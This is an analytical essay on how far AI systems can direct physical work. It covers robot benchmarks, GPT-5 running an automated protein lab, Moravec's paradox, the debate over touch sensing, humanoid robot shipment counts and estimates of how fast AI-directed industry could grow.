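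Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. Its program could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but controlled the pushes poorly. People using the manufacturer's controller learned to fetch the ball after some practice, by watching where it rolled and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more experience in robotics wrote a program that did so too. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software, which would be easy to test.

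### A laboratory that takes orders

The most productive model-directed machinery so far didn't have to move around a room. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reported the results of connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, by mixing the working parts of cells with other ingredients. The protein glows, so an instrument can use a mixture's brightness to measure how much protein it has produced.

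GPT-5 proposed mixtures and sent the designs to the laboratory. According to R&D World, Ginkgo's machines measured out the liquids, kept the mixtures at the right temperature, measured their glow and returned the data, which GPT-5 analysed before designing the next batch. The machines tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. SynBioBeta reports that the cost of ingredients fell by 40 per cent, from an earlier record of $698 per gram of protein to $422. The yield per litre also rose by 27 per cent, according to the paper *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

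The paper credits the "LLM-driven autonomous lab" with everything from designing the experiments to carrying them out. That phrase covers both GPT-5 and a building full of equipment that Ginkgo's engineers had designed, installed and programmed. R&D World mentions "minimal human intervention", which implies that people still did some of the work. According to a blog post, gu-log's *GPT-5 Becomes a Lab Scientist* (2026), people still carried bottles of chemicals and loaded the plates. The post is a weak source, and part of its commentary is AI-written.

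The 40 per cent figure compares the result with other people's earlier record, not with what scientists could have done with the same machines for six months, so it doesn't separate GPT-5's contribution from the advantage of testing 36,000 mixtures.

This laboratory is more like the warehouse with numbered shelves than a kitchen. The machines accept only certain instructions and carry them out in nearly the same way each time. Every mixture gives a number that shows how well it worked, and a bad one wastes a few drops of liquid, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and still get good results, as AlphaZero did. An AI system could direct a good deal of physical work this way, but only where somebody has already built the equivalent of Ginkgo's laboratory.

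### Walls and stairs

Elsewhere, models still have to cope with rooms that nobody has arranged for them. In one Butter-Bench task, the robot could travel at most four metres at a time, so the model had to divide longer routes into stages. The models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the destination, even though there were walls in between. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the destination in three attempts out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because failed attempts had let the robot drift round the corner. In another task, Opus turned the robot back and forth to see a bag better, lost track of which way the robot was facing and gave up.

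One model drove the robot towards a staircase to photograph the stairs as a warning, and the robot went over the edge. The models also tried to drive the robot down stairs on purpose until the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that it had wheels. Nobody can list every such fact about a more complicated machine.

Newer models interpret images more accurately. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that accuracy in reading gauges and similar instruments rose from 23 per cent with version 1.5 to 86 per cent with version 1.6, or 93 per cent when the newer model could zoom in and run code to work out proportions. Given a picture of a workshop, version 1.5 miscounted the hammers and pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there, but version 1.6 made neither mistake.

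A model can read a gauge from one picture, but to find a way through a flat it has to keep track of many pictures as the robot turns. Opus 4.7's program got the robot dog to the far side of a ball, which suggests progress on spatial tasks as well, but the program did the tracking with a distance sensor. Andon Labs does not appear to have published Butter-Bench results for any 2026 model, so we can't yet tell whether the leading models would still plan a route through a wall.

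### Noticing that a step has failed

SayCan added each skill to its record whether or not the skill had worked. If the robot dropped the sponge, the record given to the language model would still list the sponge as picked up. The network that estimated the chance of success might correct for this because it received a new camera image, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary feedback could be missing.

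People make the same kind of mistake. In the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to go forward at one metre per second for five seconds, though the other team's table was less than five metres away. The program did not check for obstacles, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

A model directing a robot can also make wrong assumptions about a person. In one Butter-Bench task, the user had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to ask where they had gone. The six models failed in all 30 attempts, while the people who did the same task never failed.

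ER 2's design is a clear improvement because it checks live video for spills, slips and misaligned parts while the robot is working. Whether the checks are reliable is much less clear. Hansen and Xu had the model sort video frames into five bands of task completion, from 0–20 per cent to 80–100 per cent. It chose the right band 57.4 per cent of the time, better than the competing models they tried. Guessing would give about 20 per cent if the bands were equally common. Some of the errors are probably harmless confusions between neighbouring bands, but a robot that judges a task 90 per cent complete when it is only 70 per cent complete may move on too early.

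A supervisor can also report failures that didn't happen. In an invented example, a robot gets 95 per cent of its steps right, and the model watching it judges both successes and failures correctly 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 steps there will be 50 failures, and the model will catch 45 of them. It will also wrongly reject 95 of the 950 successes, so about two out of three alarms will be false. Each false alarm may make the robot repeat a step it has already done, which matters little if the step was closing a drawer but does matter if it was adding salt.

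### Knowing when to stop

On SayCan's longest tasks, most failures happened because the language model chose "done" too soon, for example after the robot had brought one of two things. Three years later, a Butter-Bench task required the robot to wait for the user to confirm that they had taken the butter. In one trial, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Across all the models, 10 per cent of attempts at this task succeeded. People succeeded in 67 per cent, their only score below 100, so even someone with common sense can easily forget to wait for confirmation. In one of the models' few successes, Claude Opus 4.1 told the user that the robot would leave once they had taken the butter, and then used the wait command.

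ER 2 can find a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee is flowing at 50 millilitres a second, stopping a second late pours 50 millilitres too much.

Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. Google DeepMind still tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. Its definition of such work includes settings where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property, which would seem to cover drilling into a wall with pipes behind it.

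## Controlling a robot's movements

A planning model can instruct a robot to pick up a light bulb, but the robot also needs a way to control how far its gripper opens, how fast it approaches and how hard it squeezes. People control these things without noticing. This kind of control seems the least like chess of any part of physical labour, and roboticists were saying how hard it was well before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

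### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move was difficult or impossible. Other researchers later called this Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

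Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills until they feel effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them. To catch a ball, however, a robot has to match a far more refined skill.

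The explanation does not fit face recognition well. People have recognised faces for far longer than they have held conversations, yet computers roughly matched people at recognising faces in photographs around 2014, years before they could hold a decent conversation. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes further. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI, and that it describes what AI researchers think worth working on. This could happen because researchers gain nothing from a task that is trivial for both people and machines, and tend to avoid one that is hopeless for both, so the tasks they talk about are mostly those where the two differ.

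In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes the more limited claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but couldn't outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s. If Erdil is right, a machine's skill at chess is no reason to expect that it can control a robot's hands well, or that it can't.

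### Elephants and soda cans

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the evolutionary argument to how AI should be built. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reason must be "rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. The title comes from his argument that it would be unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess.

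Brooks's group built robots that had no central plan. One of them, Herbert, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. A laser sensor steered the robot until it faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. If someone put a can in Herbert's hand, the arm would carry it off as usual. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot should keep looking instead of relying on a stored description.

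Brooks was wrong about the order in which engineers would have to work, because language models learned to converse and prove theorems without bodies. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he admits that this was head-spinning for most researchers, including him. His advice that robots should keep looking at the world has held up better. SayCan could record a sponge as picked up when the robot had dropped it, a mistake Herbert could not make.

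*Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) takes its title from Rodney Brooks's paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess". The article, published on 2 March 2026 in the two roboticists' newsletter, *What to Tell the Robot*, describes a game on a vintage Star Wars chess set with figurines for pieces. Neither Tellex and her nephew nor ChatGPT could tell by looking whether Chewbacca was a knight or a bishop. The people picked up the piece and found a knight printed on its base, whereas ChatGPT could only have asked someone else to do that.

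A system that directs people can ask them to turn the figurine over, but a robot has to do it itself. It may never have learned to, because the people who demonstrate tasks to robots can usually see what they are doing and have little reason to check. Tellex and Watkins therefore recommend methods that represent what the robot doesn't know and let it discover useful actions its demonstrators never performed.

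### A chair in Singapore

In April 2018, Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?*, a good measure of what robots could do at the time. They used two industrial arms with simple two-fingered grippers, force sensors and one depth camera. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly*, the arms assembled a chair frame from randomly scattered parts in a single take.

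NTU's *MAE Robot assembles an IKEA chair* (2018) reports that the robot found the parts in 3 seconds, planned its arm movements in 11 minutes and 21 seconds, and assembled the chair in 8 minutes and 55 seconds. Scientific American reported that the engineers had written the program by hand, without machine learning. They would have had to rewrite much of it for a different chair. The Economist's *IKEA furniture and the limits of AI* said that a person could assemble the chair in a fraction of the time, and called Moravec's paradox a fundamental truth that a bit more research was unlikely to change.

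### From pictures to movements

Since then, robots have begun to learn movements from examples, much as language models learn to write. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) made the vision-language-action model well known. Its developers started with a network that had already learned to answer questions about pictures by training on images and text from the web. They then trained it on a mixture of web material and recordings of robots that people had steered around an office kitchen.

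RT-2 takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and produces a string of eight numbers. One number indicates whether the task is finished, three move the gripper through space, three rotate it and the last opens or closes it. Each number can take one of 256 values, so the network can produce a movement the same way it produces a word. The arm carries out the movement, the camera takes another picture and the process repeats. The largest version could produce only one to three commands a second.

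Folding a shirt requires a robot to make many movements in quick succession. In 2024 Physical Intelligence, a startup in San Francisco, introduced π0, a model that produces runs of up to 50 movements at a time. The smaller of its two networks starts with random movements and adjusts them over ten passes until they resemble what a skilled operator would have done in that situation. At 50 movements a second, a ten-second task needs 500 of them. If the robot chose each one separately, it could drift off course at any of 500 decisions, whereas runs of 50 reduce the number of decisions to ten. However, the robot doesn't use new camera images during part of each run, so a cup may slip before the next image reaches the network.

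The examples come mostly from teleoperation. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, describes an operator holding a copy of the robot's arms, or a pair of virtual-reality controllers, and repeating a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Training then adjusts the network until its movements match the operator's. This works well for towels, which can crumple in more ways than a programmer could list.

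A robot that learns by copying an operator gets little training in recovering from mistakes. A good operator rarely drops a towel, so the recordings contain few examples of picking one up again. If the robot makes a small error, it ends up in a position the operator was never in, where its next error is likely to be larger.

Practice can help a robot control its movements. Physical Intelligence introduced a model called π\*0.6 in November 2025. The robot first learned by copying, then attempted the tasks while a person watched and took over when something went wrong. Another network estimated how close each attempt was to completion. The training labelled movements as good if they brought the task closer to completion than expected, and the robot then favoured such movements. The company reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved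 the failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

Robots can also practise in simulation, as AlphaZero did. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated experience. An ordinary algorithm worked out which turns to make, and the hand completed them in 60 per cent of attempts with a moderately scrambled cube and in 20 per cent with the hardest scrambles. The result illustrates Moravec's paradox, because a computer quickly solved a puzzle that baffles most people, but the hand often failed to carry out the turns.

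Simulation works best where engineers can describe the physics accurately. A robot's legs and a flat floor are much easier to simulate than a wet towel, which helps explain why robots could do backflips before they could do laundry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, reports that industry executives consider such acrobatics a misleading sign of progress, under a headline that also describes robots as "close to figuring out door handles".

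### Strange objects and strange rooms

RT-2 also provides the most direct evidence on whether knowledge from text and pictures improves movement. In tests with objects, backgrounds or rooms missing from its robot recordings, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model without comparable web training. When asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, RT-2 could choose a rock. The web training improved the robot's choice of which object to pick up, but RT-2's developers acknowledged that it had taught the robot no new ways of moving.

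Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 (2025) in about a hundred different places, then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in. With that much variety in its training, it did nearly as well as a version that had practised in the test rooms. This matters because a robot that needs fresh training in every house is of little use to a tradesperson. However, the tasks were ones that even a fairly clumsy robot can complete, such as putting dishes in a sink.

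Outside testers have obtained lower scores. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0 in more than 300 trials, with objects and scenes they chose themselves. It usually behaved sensibly, but it finished simple tasks only about 20 to 50 per cent of the time and sometimes froze partway through.

RoboArena, a project that universities started in 2025, makes such tests harder to rig. Evaluators at different laboratories all use the same type of robot arm, but each chooses the room, the objects and the task on the day, so developers can't train for the test. The evaluators run two models in turn without knowing which is which, and record which did better. From hundreds of these comparisons the organisers calculate a ranking, much as chess federations calculate ratings. The ranking doesn't show whether even the top model is any good. RoboArena is also not wholly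 independent, because two of its authors founded Physical Intelligence, whose models it compares.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge set 50 longer household tasks in a simulator, most of which took several minutes and involved several rooms or objects. It gave every team 10,000 demonstrations. The winning team built its entry on π0.5 and scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks.

People had recorded those demonstrations by steering the same simulated robot, so its body was capable of all 50 tasks. The entries lacked the ability to control it. This supports Binder's view that hardware is not the bottleneck, although a simulated gripper never overheats or wears out, and the organisers had no reason to keep recordings of failed attempts.

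### Robots that earn their keep

Employers care more about how long a robot can work without help than about its success rate. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, reported in June 2025 that its robot took about four seconds to handle a package on a conveyor belt and turned the barcode the right way about 95 per cent of the time. That speed is respectable, but it means the robot places a package wrongly about every 80 seconds. Whether this matters depends on how serious the mistake is. A scanner further down the belt can reject a wrongly placed package, but an employer would soon stop using a robot that dropped a plate that often.

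Figure also sent robots to BMW's car factory in South Carolina, where they lifted sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. The targets were to load three parts in an 84-second cycle, place more than 99 per cent of them correctly and need no human help during a shift. At that pace, a robot would load almost 1,300 parts in a ten-hour shift and, if it only just met the accuracy target, misplace about a dozen. The reported total averages about 72 parts an hour, little more than half the target pace, perhaps because the robots spent time waiting for the line.

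Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit, has carried plastic crates in a Georgia warehouse under a commercial contract since June 2024. The company announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 crates, an average of about 200 a day. A person moving one every 20 seconds could move 200 in a little over an hour.

Digit works in an area separated from people, and Brooks's essay explains why that is common. Walking robots keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard, and when they fall, their metal legs can whip round. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, so its motors need far more energy to steady it. It also has twice as far to fall, so the fall would release about sixteen times as much energy. A commenter on the essay, apparently an Agility employee, said the company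 planned to have a robot safe enough to work beside people within 24 months, but Brooks doubted it would.

Humanoids are a tiny fraction of working robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, and most of these repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Driverless taxis use learned control in paid work on a much larger scale than humanoids do. Remote staff monitor the cars and occasionally send them instructions. But a taxi has to avoid contact with objects, so the success of driverless taxis is poor evidence about how well AI can control robot hands.

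It is often hard to tell how much of a robot's work a person is doing. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of the humanoids that mingled with guests. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO a year later, it said its staff could steer the robot through chores it had not learned. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried NEO found that a person was steering it throughout. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

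The operator presumably knew how to load a dishwasher. Something in the robot, the controls or the video link made a job of a few seconds take several minutes, and a more intelligent operator would still have faced some of that delay.

### Whether cameras are enough

Brooks thinks touch is what robots are missing. He notes that by 2025 Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands. He calls the idea that such robots will replace human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest, since his company sells warehouse robots on wheels and investors have asked him why he bothers. But he also used robot grippers at Stanford in the 1970s, and a company he later founded sold thousands of factory robots with arms.

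Brooks argues that engineers prepared the data behind machine learning's great successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, even though these systems seem to learn everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into short slices and bands of frequency, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks receive pixels in a grid and are built to recognise a cat wherever it appears. Language models receive text already broken into useful fragments. In each case, people had long known how to record the signal and send it to somebody who could understand it, but nobody has learned to record a touch and play it back.

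Earlier image networks relied on assumptions that engineers built in, such as that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture. Engineers have since removed many of these assumptions, and from 2020 onwards image networks have done very well without the one about cats, given enough pictures. Touch might also need careful preparation of this kind at first and less of it later, so the early history of image recognition is a weak guide to how much touch will need in the long run.

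His evidence from human hands is stronger. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip before the movement is visible. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fails to pick up a match from the table and takes about four times as long to light one.

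The woman in the video does light the match with her fingertips anaesthetised. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that she had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingertips, so the video shows what happens when a person loses a sense, and a machine that never had the sense might learn to manage differently. However, she could still feel force in the rest of her hand and in her arm muscles, which a robot trained only on video could not.

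Another reader brought up a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and she couldn't do what factory workers do all day. His own example was reaching into a bag without looking, recognising several objects in a pocket and pulling out the right one. The reader who made the objection about lost senses had also suggested other sensors, such as infrared and ultrasound. Brooks answered that he was only denying that ordinary cameras would be enough, not arguing against other sensors.

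So the claim is narrower than the essay's title, and it is also hard to reconcile with robotic surgery. Surgeons have carried out millions of operations with da Vinci robots, whose instruments gave them almost no sense of force until a new model arrived in 2024. They learned to judge how hard they were pulling a thread by watching the tissue stretch. Force feedback does help them work more gently. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, reports that it let surgeons use up to 43 per cent less force in preclinical tests.

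Robots have also learned to do some delicate tasks without touch sensors. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a pair of cheap robot arms called ALOHA, guided by cameras, to do tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. After about ten minutes of demonstrations for each task, the arms succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time, though the objects were always the same and in roughly the same place.

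Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed a mock Olympics of chores that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted several such events, including turning a key and washing a greasy pan. Its robots, which also lacked touch sensors, succeeded in about half of their attempts. The company chose the events and reported its own results, but they are better than a reader would have expected from Brooks's essay, published three months earlier. According to Deccan Herald, the robotics researcher Chris Paxton was among those who immediately disagreed with the essay.

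Manufacturers have been adding touch sensors to robots, which suggests that Brooks is right about the value of touch. Figure's next robot, unveiled about two weeks after his essay appeared, has fingertip sensors that the company says can detect a weight of three grams. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan uses force sensors to push items into crowded fabric bins without crushing what is already there. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the items in stock at roughly the speed of its workers, and calls a person for the rest.

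Robots need training data as well as sensors, and Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has a way of collecting it that Brooks praises. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own while sensors in the robot hand record each contact. The wearer feels only the forces at the joints. Brooks first wrote that the device relayed the contacts to the wearer's fingertips, but later corrected this. He expects this kind of research to be slow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that it usually takes ten to twenty years to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration.

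### What a remote operator brings

Binder, by contrast, argues that today's robot hands cannot be what holds robots back, because people have done skilled work with less capable ones. Besides the remote manipulators and underwater robots, he cites the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch, which amputees have used to farm and weld.

The hook is slightly less numb than he suggests, because its cable runs to a harness across the shoulders, where the wearer can feel some of the pull. More importantly, the farmer has a lifetime of experience in a body. Before he had the hook, he already knew how a sack of grain would sag when he lifted it. Surgeons, divers and everyone else who has operated a machine from a distance also had bodily experience to draw on. Their success shows that the machine can do the job when a mind with that experience controls it,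 but not whether a mind formed mostly by text could acquire the experience.

Binder avoids this problem by including real-time control in his definition of the AI. By that definition, the AI need only be able to do what a remote operator could do with the same robot. An operator can do a great deal with a surgical robot, but in 2025 an operator using NEO took five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. An AI might outdo the operator by reacting faster, never getting bored or practising far longer, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it would.

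The two sources of difficulty can be measured separately by comparing three results on the same job: a person working by hand, a practised operator working through the robot, and an AI controlling the same robot. The gap between the first two is due to the machine and its controls, including any missing sense of touch. The gap between the operator and the AI is due to how well the AI controls the robot. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, nearly all of the shortfall was between the operator and the AI, as Binder would expect, while the demonstration of NEO showed a large gap between working by hand and working through the robot.

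Some of the disagreement disappears if people can change the work to suit the machine. Binder doesn't expect robots to stay at human workstations or hold human tools, because a factory can bolt the tool directly to the robot's arm. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) asks why a robot can't hold a pipette, but the machines in Ginkgo's biology laboratory measured out GPT-5's mixtures without holding one. Brooks is criticising the idea of a humanoid that can step into any human job without anything being rearranged. He expects plenty of specialised robots within fifteen years, some with wheels and suction cups, and thinks people will still call them humanoids.

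They still disagree about jobs that nobody can rearrange to suit a robot, such as finding a leak behind a bath in an old house or washing a frail person. An experiment could test Brooks's case by training two models on the same demonstrations, one with touch data and one without. If the model without touch stopped improving at jobs like finding keys in a bag, however much video it received, he would be right that cameras are not enough. If it caught up with the other model, touch data would be helpful but not necessary.

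Binder's case requires a general model that can control an unfamiliar robot as well as a person can after about the same amount of practice. In the closest test so far, Anthropic's trial with the robot dog, people learned to use the robot to fetch the ball, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

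## Expanding from single jobs to a whole economy

Robots as capable as plumbers would hardly change an economy if only a few thousand existed and each cost half a million dollars. How much physical work an AI system could direct also depends on how many people it could recruit, how fast factories could build robots and what the robots would cost.

### Today's workers and robots

Most work still has to happen in a particular place. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, used the US Labor Department's descriptions of occupations to rule out those that involve things like working outdoors or operating vehicles. The remaining 37 per cent of American jobs, which paid 46 per cent of all wages, could be done at home. In the same year, the International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at about 18 per cent. Far fewer people work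 from home than could. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 23 per cent of Americans at work in early 2024 did any of their paid work there.

An AI capable of remote work could take over about a third of American jobs without doing any physical labour. It could do the rest only by directing people or machines.

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The total grew by 9 per cent in a year, and at that rate it would double every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

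Humanoid robots are much rarer, and estimates of their number vary widely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that the federation's first count found about 7,000 sales in 2025. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a Xinhua figure of 14,400 shipped that year by Chinese makers alone, roughly 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. The federation counts only robots that operate autonomously and leaves out consumer and military ones, which may explain much of the gap.

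The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also relies on IDC but gives China a smaller share than Koetsier does, perhaps because it counts robots shipped within China and Koetsier counts those from Chinese makers. An industry alliance in China claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, more than any of these firms counted worldwide (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot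 Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

Even on the lowest count, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, doubling about every six months. But people build these robots, and a new product can easily grow fast from almost nothing. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some of them, and companies were using others to produce training data. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, were trying out a few or a few dozen in each plant.

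### A tenfold rise from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, try to estimate how fast physical production could grow once AI can do people's cognitive work. They describe the paper, written for the research organisation Forethought, as a rough note in which they have limited confidence. They expect growth to come in stages. AI would first direct human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors, and reorganise the factories they work in. Robots that can build more robots would come next, and eventually microscopic machines.

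The first stage doesn't require better robots, so it could start soonest. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply gains of 2x from better workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from more manual workers, then round 12x down to 10x.

The factor for better workers comes from studies that compare people in similar jobs. In one study, the standard deviation of output (a measure of how widely people differ) was a fifth of the average. A worker three standard deviations above the average would produce 1.6 times as much as an average one, or 1.9 times as much using a second study's figures. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. A factor of 2 therefore requires AI to make ordinary workers slightly better than the best person in a large factory. Some of that person's lead comes from strength, stamina or caring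 about the job. The best trial of novices guided by language models also did not show that guidance helped.

For the effect of better-run firms, Davidson and Hadshar choose a multiplier of 3. They cite research suggesting that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, one of the technical posts behind his essay, Binder found much less room for improvement. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, but only about a third of the spread between plants comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could plausibly improve. The rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error.

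A third of 50 per cent is about 17 per cent, so on Binder's figures the factor is less than 1.2. The 90th percentile is lower than two standard deviations above the mean, but extending his figures that far would raise the factor only to about 1.3. Some of the research behind the factor of 3 also measures output per worker, which can be high because a firm owns more machinery, and good advice from an AI system does not add machinery.

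The last factor assumes that people who lose office jobs move into manual work. If the 37 per cent of American workers whose jobs can be done remotely, by Dingel and Neiman's estimate, all joined the other 63 per cent, the second group would become 1.6 times as large. Builders and factory workers are a smaller group, so their number could more than double. But only 18 per cent of the world's workers could move in this way, which would enlarge the rest of the workforce by about a fifth.

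The new workers would also have to share the existing machines. In a common economic model, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of labour's share of income. If that share is 0.6, doubling the number of workers without adding machines multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

Suppose instead that guidance gets people halfway to the best workers' output, better management adds 25 per cent, and twice as many workers share the same machines. Output would then be 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.5, or about 2.8, times its current level. These numbers are guesses too, and AI that invented better methods might raise output further. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 35 years to expand that much, so even this smaller increase would be an enormous change if it happened quickly.

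### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth from human labour to run out because the number of people can't multiply in a year. Robots could continue that growth if factories full of them made the parts for more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling when they wrote.

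One of the two methods in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates how quickly factories produce as much as they are worth. The paper gives American manufacturing's value added (what firms earn from sales minus what they pay for materials and services) as $2.6 billion in 2022, from physical capital of $5.4 billion. Both figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency whose data the paper cites, puts manufacturing's value added that year at roughly $2.6 trillion, about a tenth of the American economy. Capital of $5.4 trillion also fits the agency's data, from which the paper derives a total of about $27 trillion for all private plant and equipment in the country.

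The mistake doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are too small by the same factor. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten this to a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and AI could make them more productive. They base the productivity gain on the factors of 2 and 3 for better workers and firms. If Binder's much lower figure for firms is right, the doubling time stays closer to two years.

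The method also treats manufacturing as if it could grow alone. Factories need electricity and ore, so the machinery in power stations and mines would have to double as well. The $2.6 trillion also includes food and medicine, which can't be used to make machine tools.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster over time because goods usually get cheaper as companies gain experience making them. They guess that the number must double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take six months each, and the following three would take three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years.

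Extending such a curve very far is risky. Davidson and Hadshar's own calculation, which takes the number of humanoids from 100,000 to 100 trillion, gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. They use biology to set a more sensible limit, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But fruit flies find their food ready to eat, whereas building a robot requires motors, chips and bearings from many different factories.

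### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's estimate accounts for the mines and power stations directly. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what roughly 400 industries buy from one another. He combines these with data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns, then calculates how fast the whole economy could expand if robots and computers replaced all the workers.

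Suppose an economy makes only machinery. Making $1 of machinery a year uses up 50 cents' worth of machinery as materials and requires another $1 worth as equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. After replacing what was used up or worn out, the economy has 40 cents left to build new equipment. It can therefore grow at 40 per cent a year and, with continuous compounding, double in about 21 months. If the same equipment ran for twice as many hours without wearing out any faster, the economy would grow at 90 per cent a year and double in about nine months.

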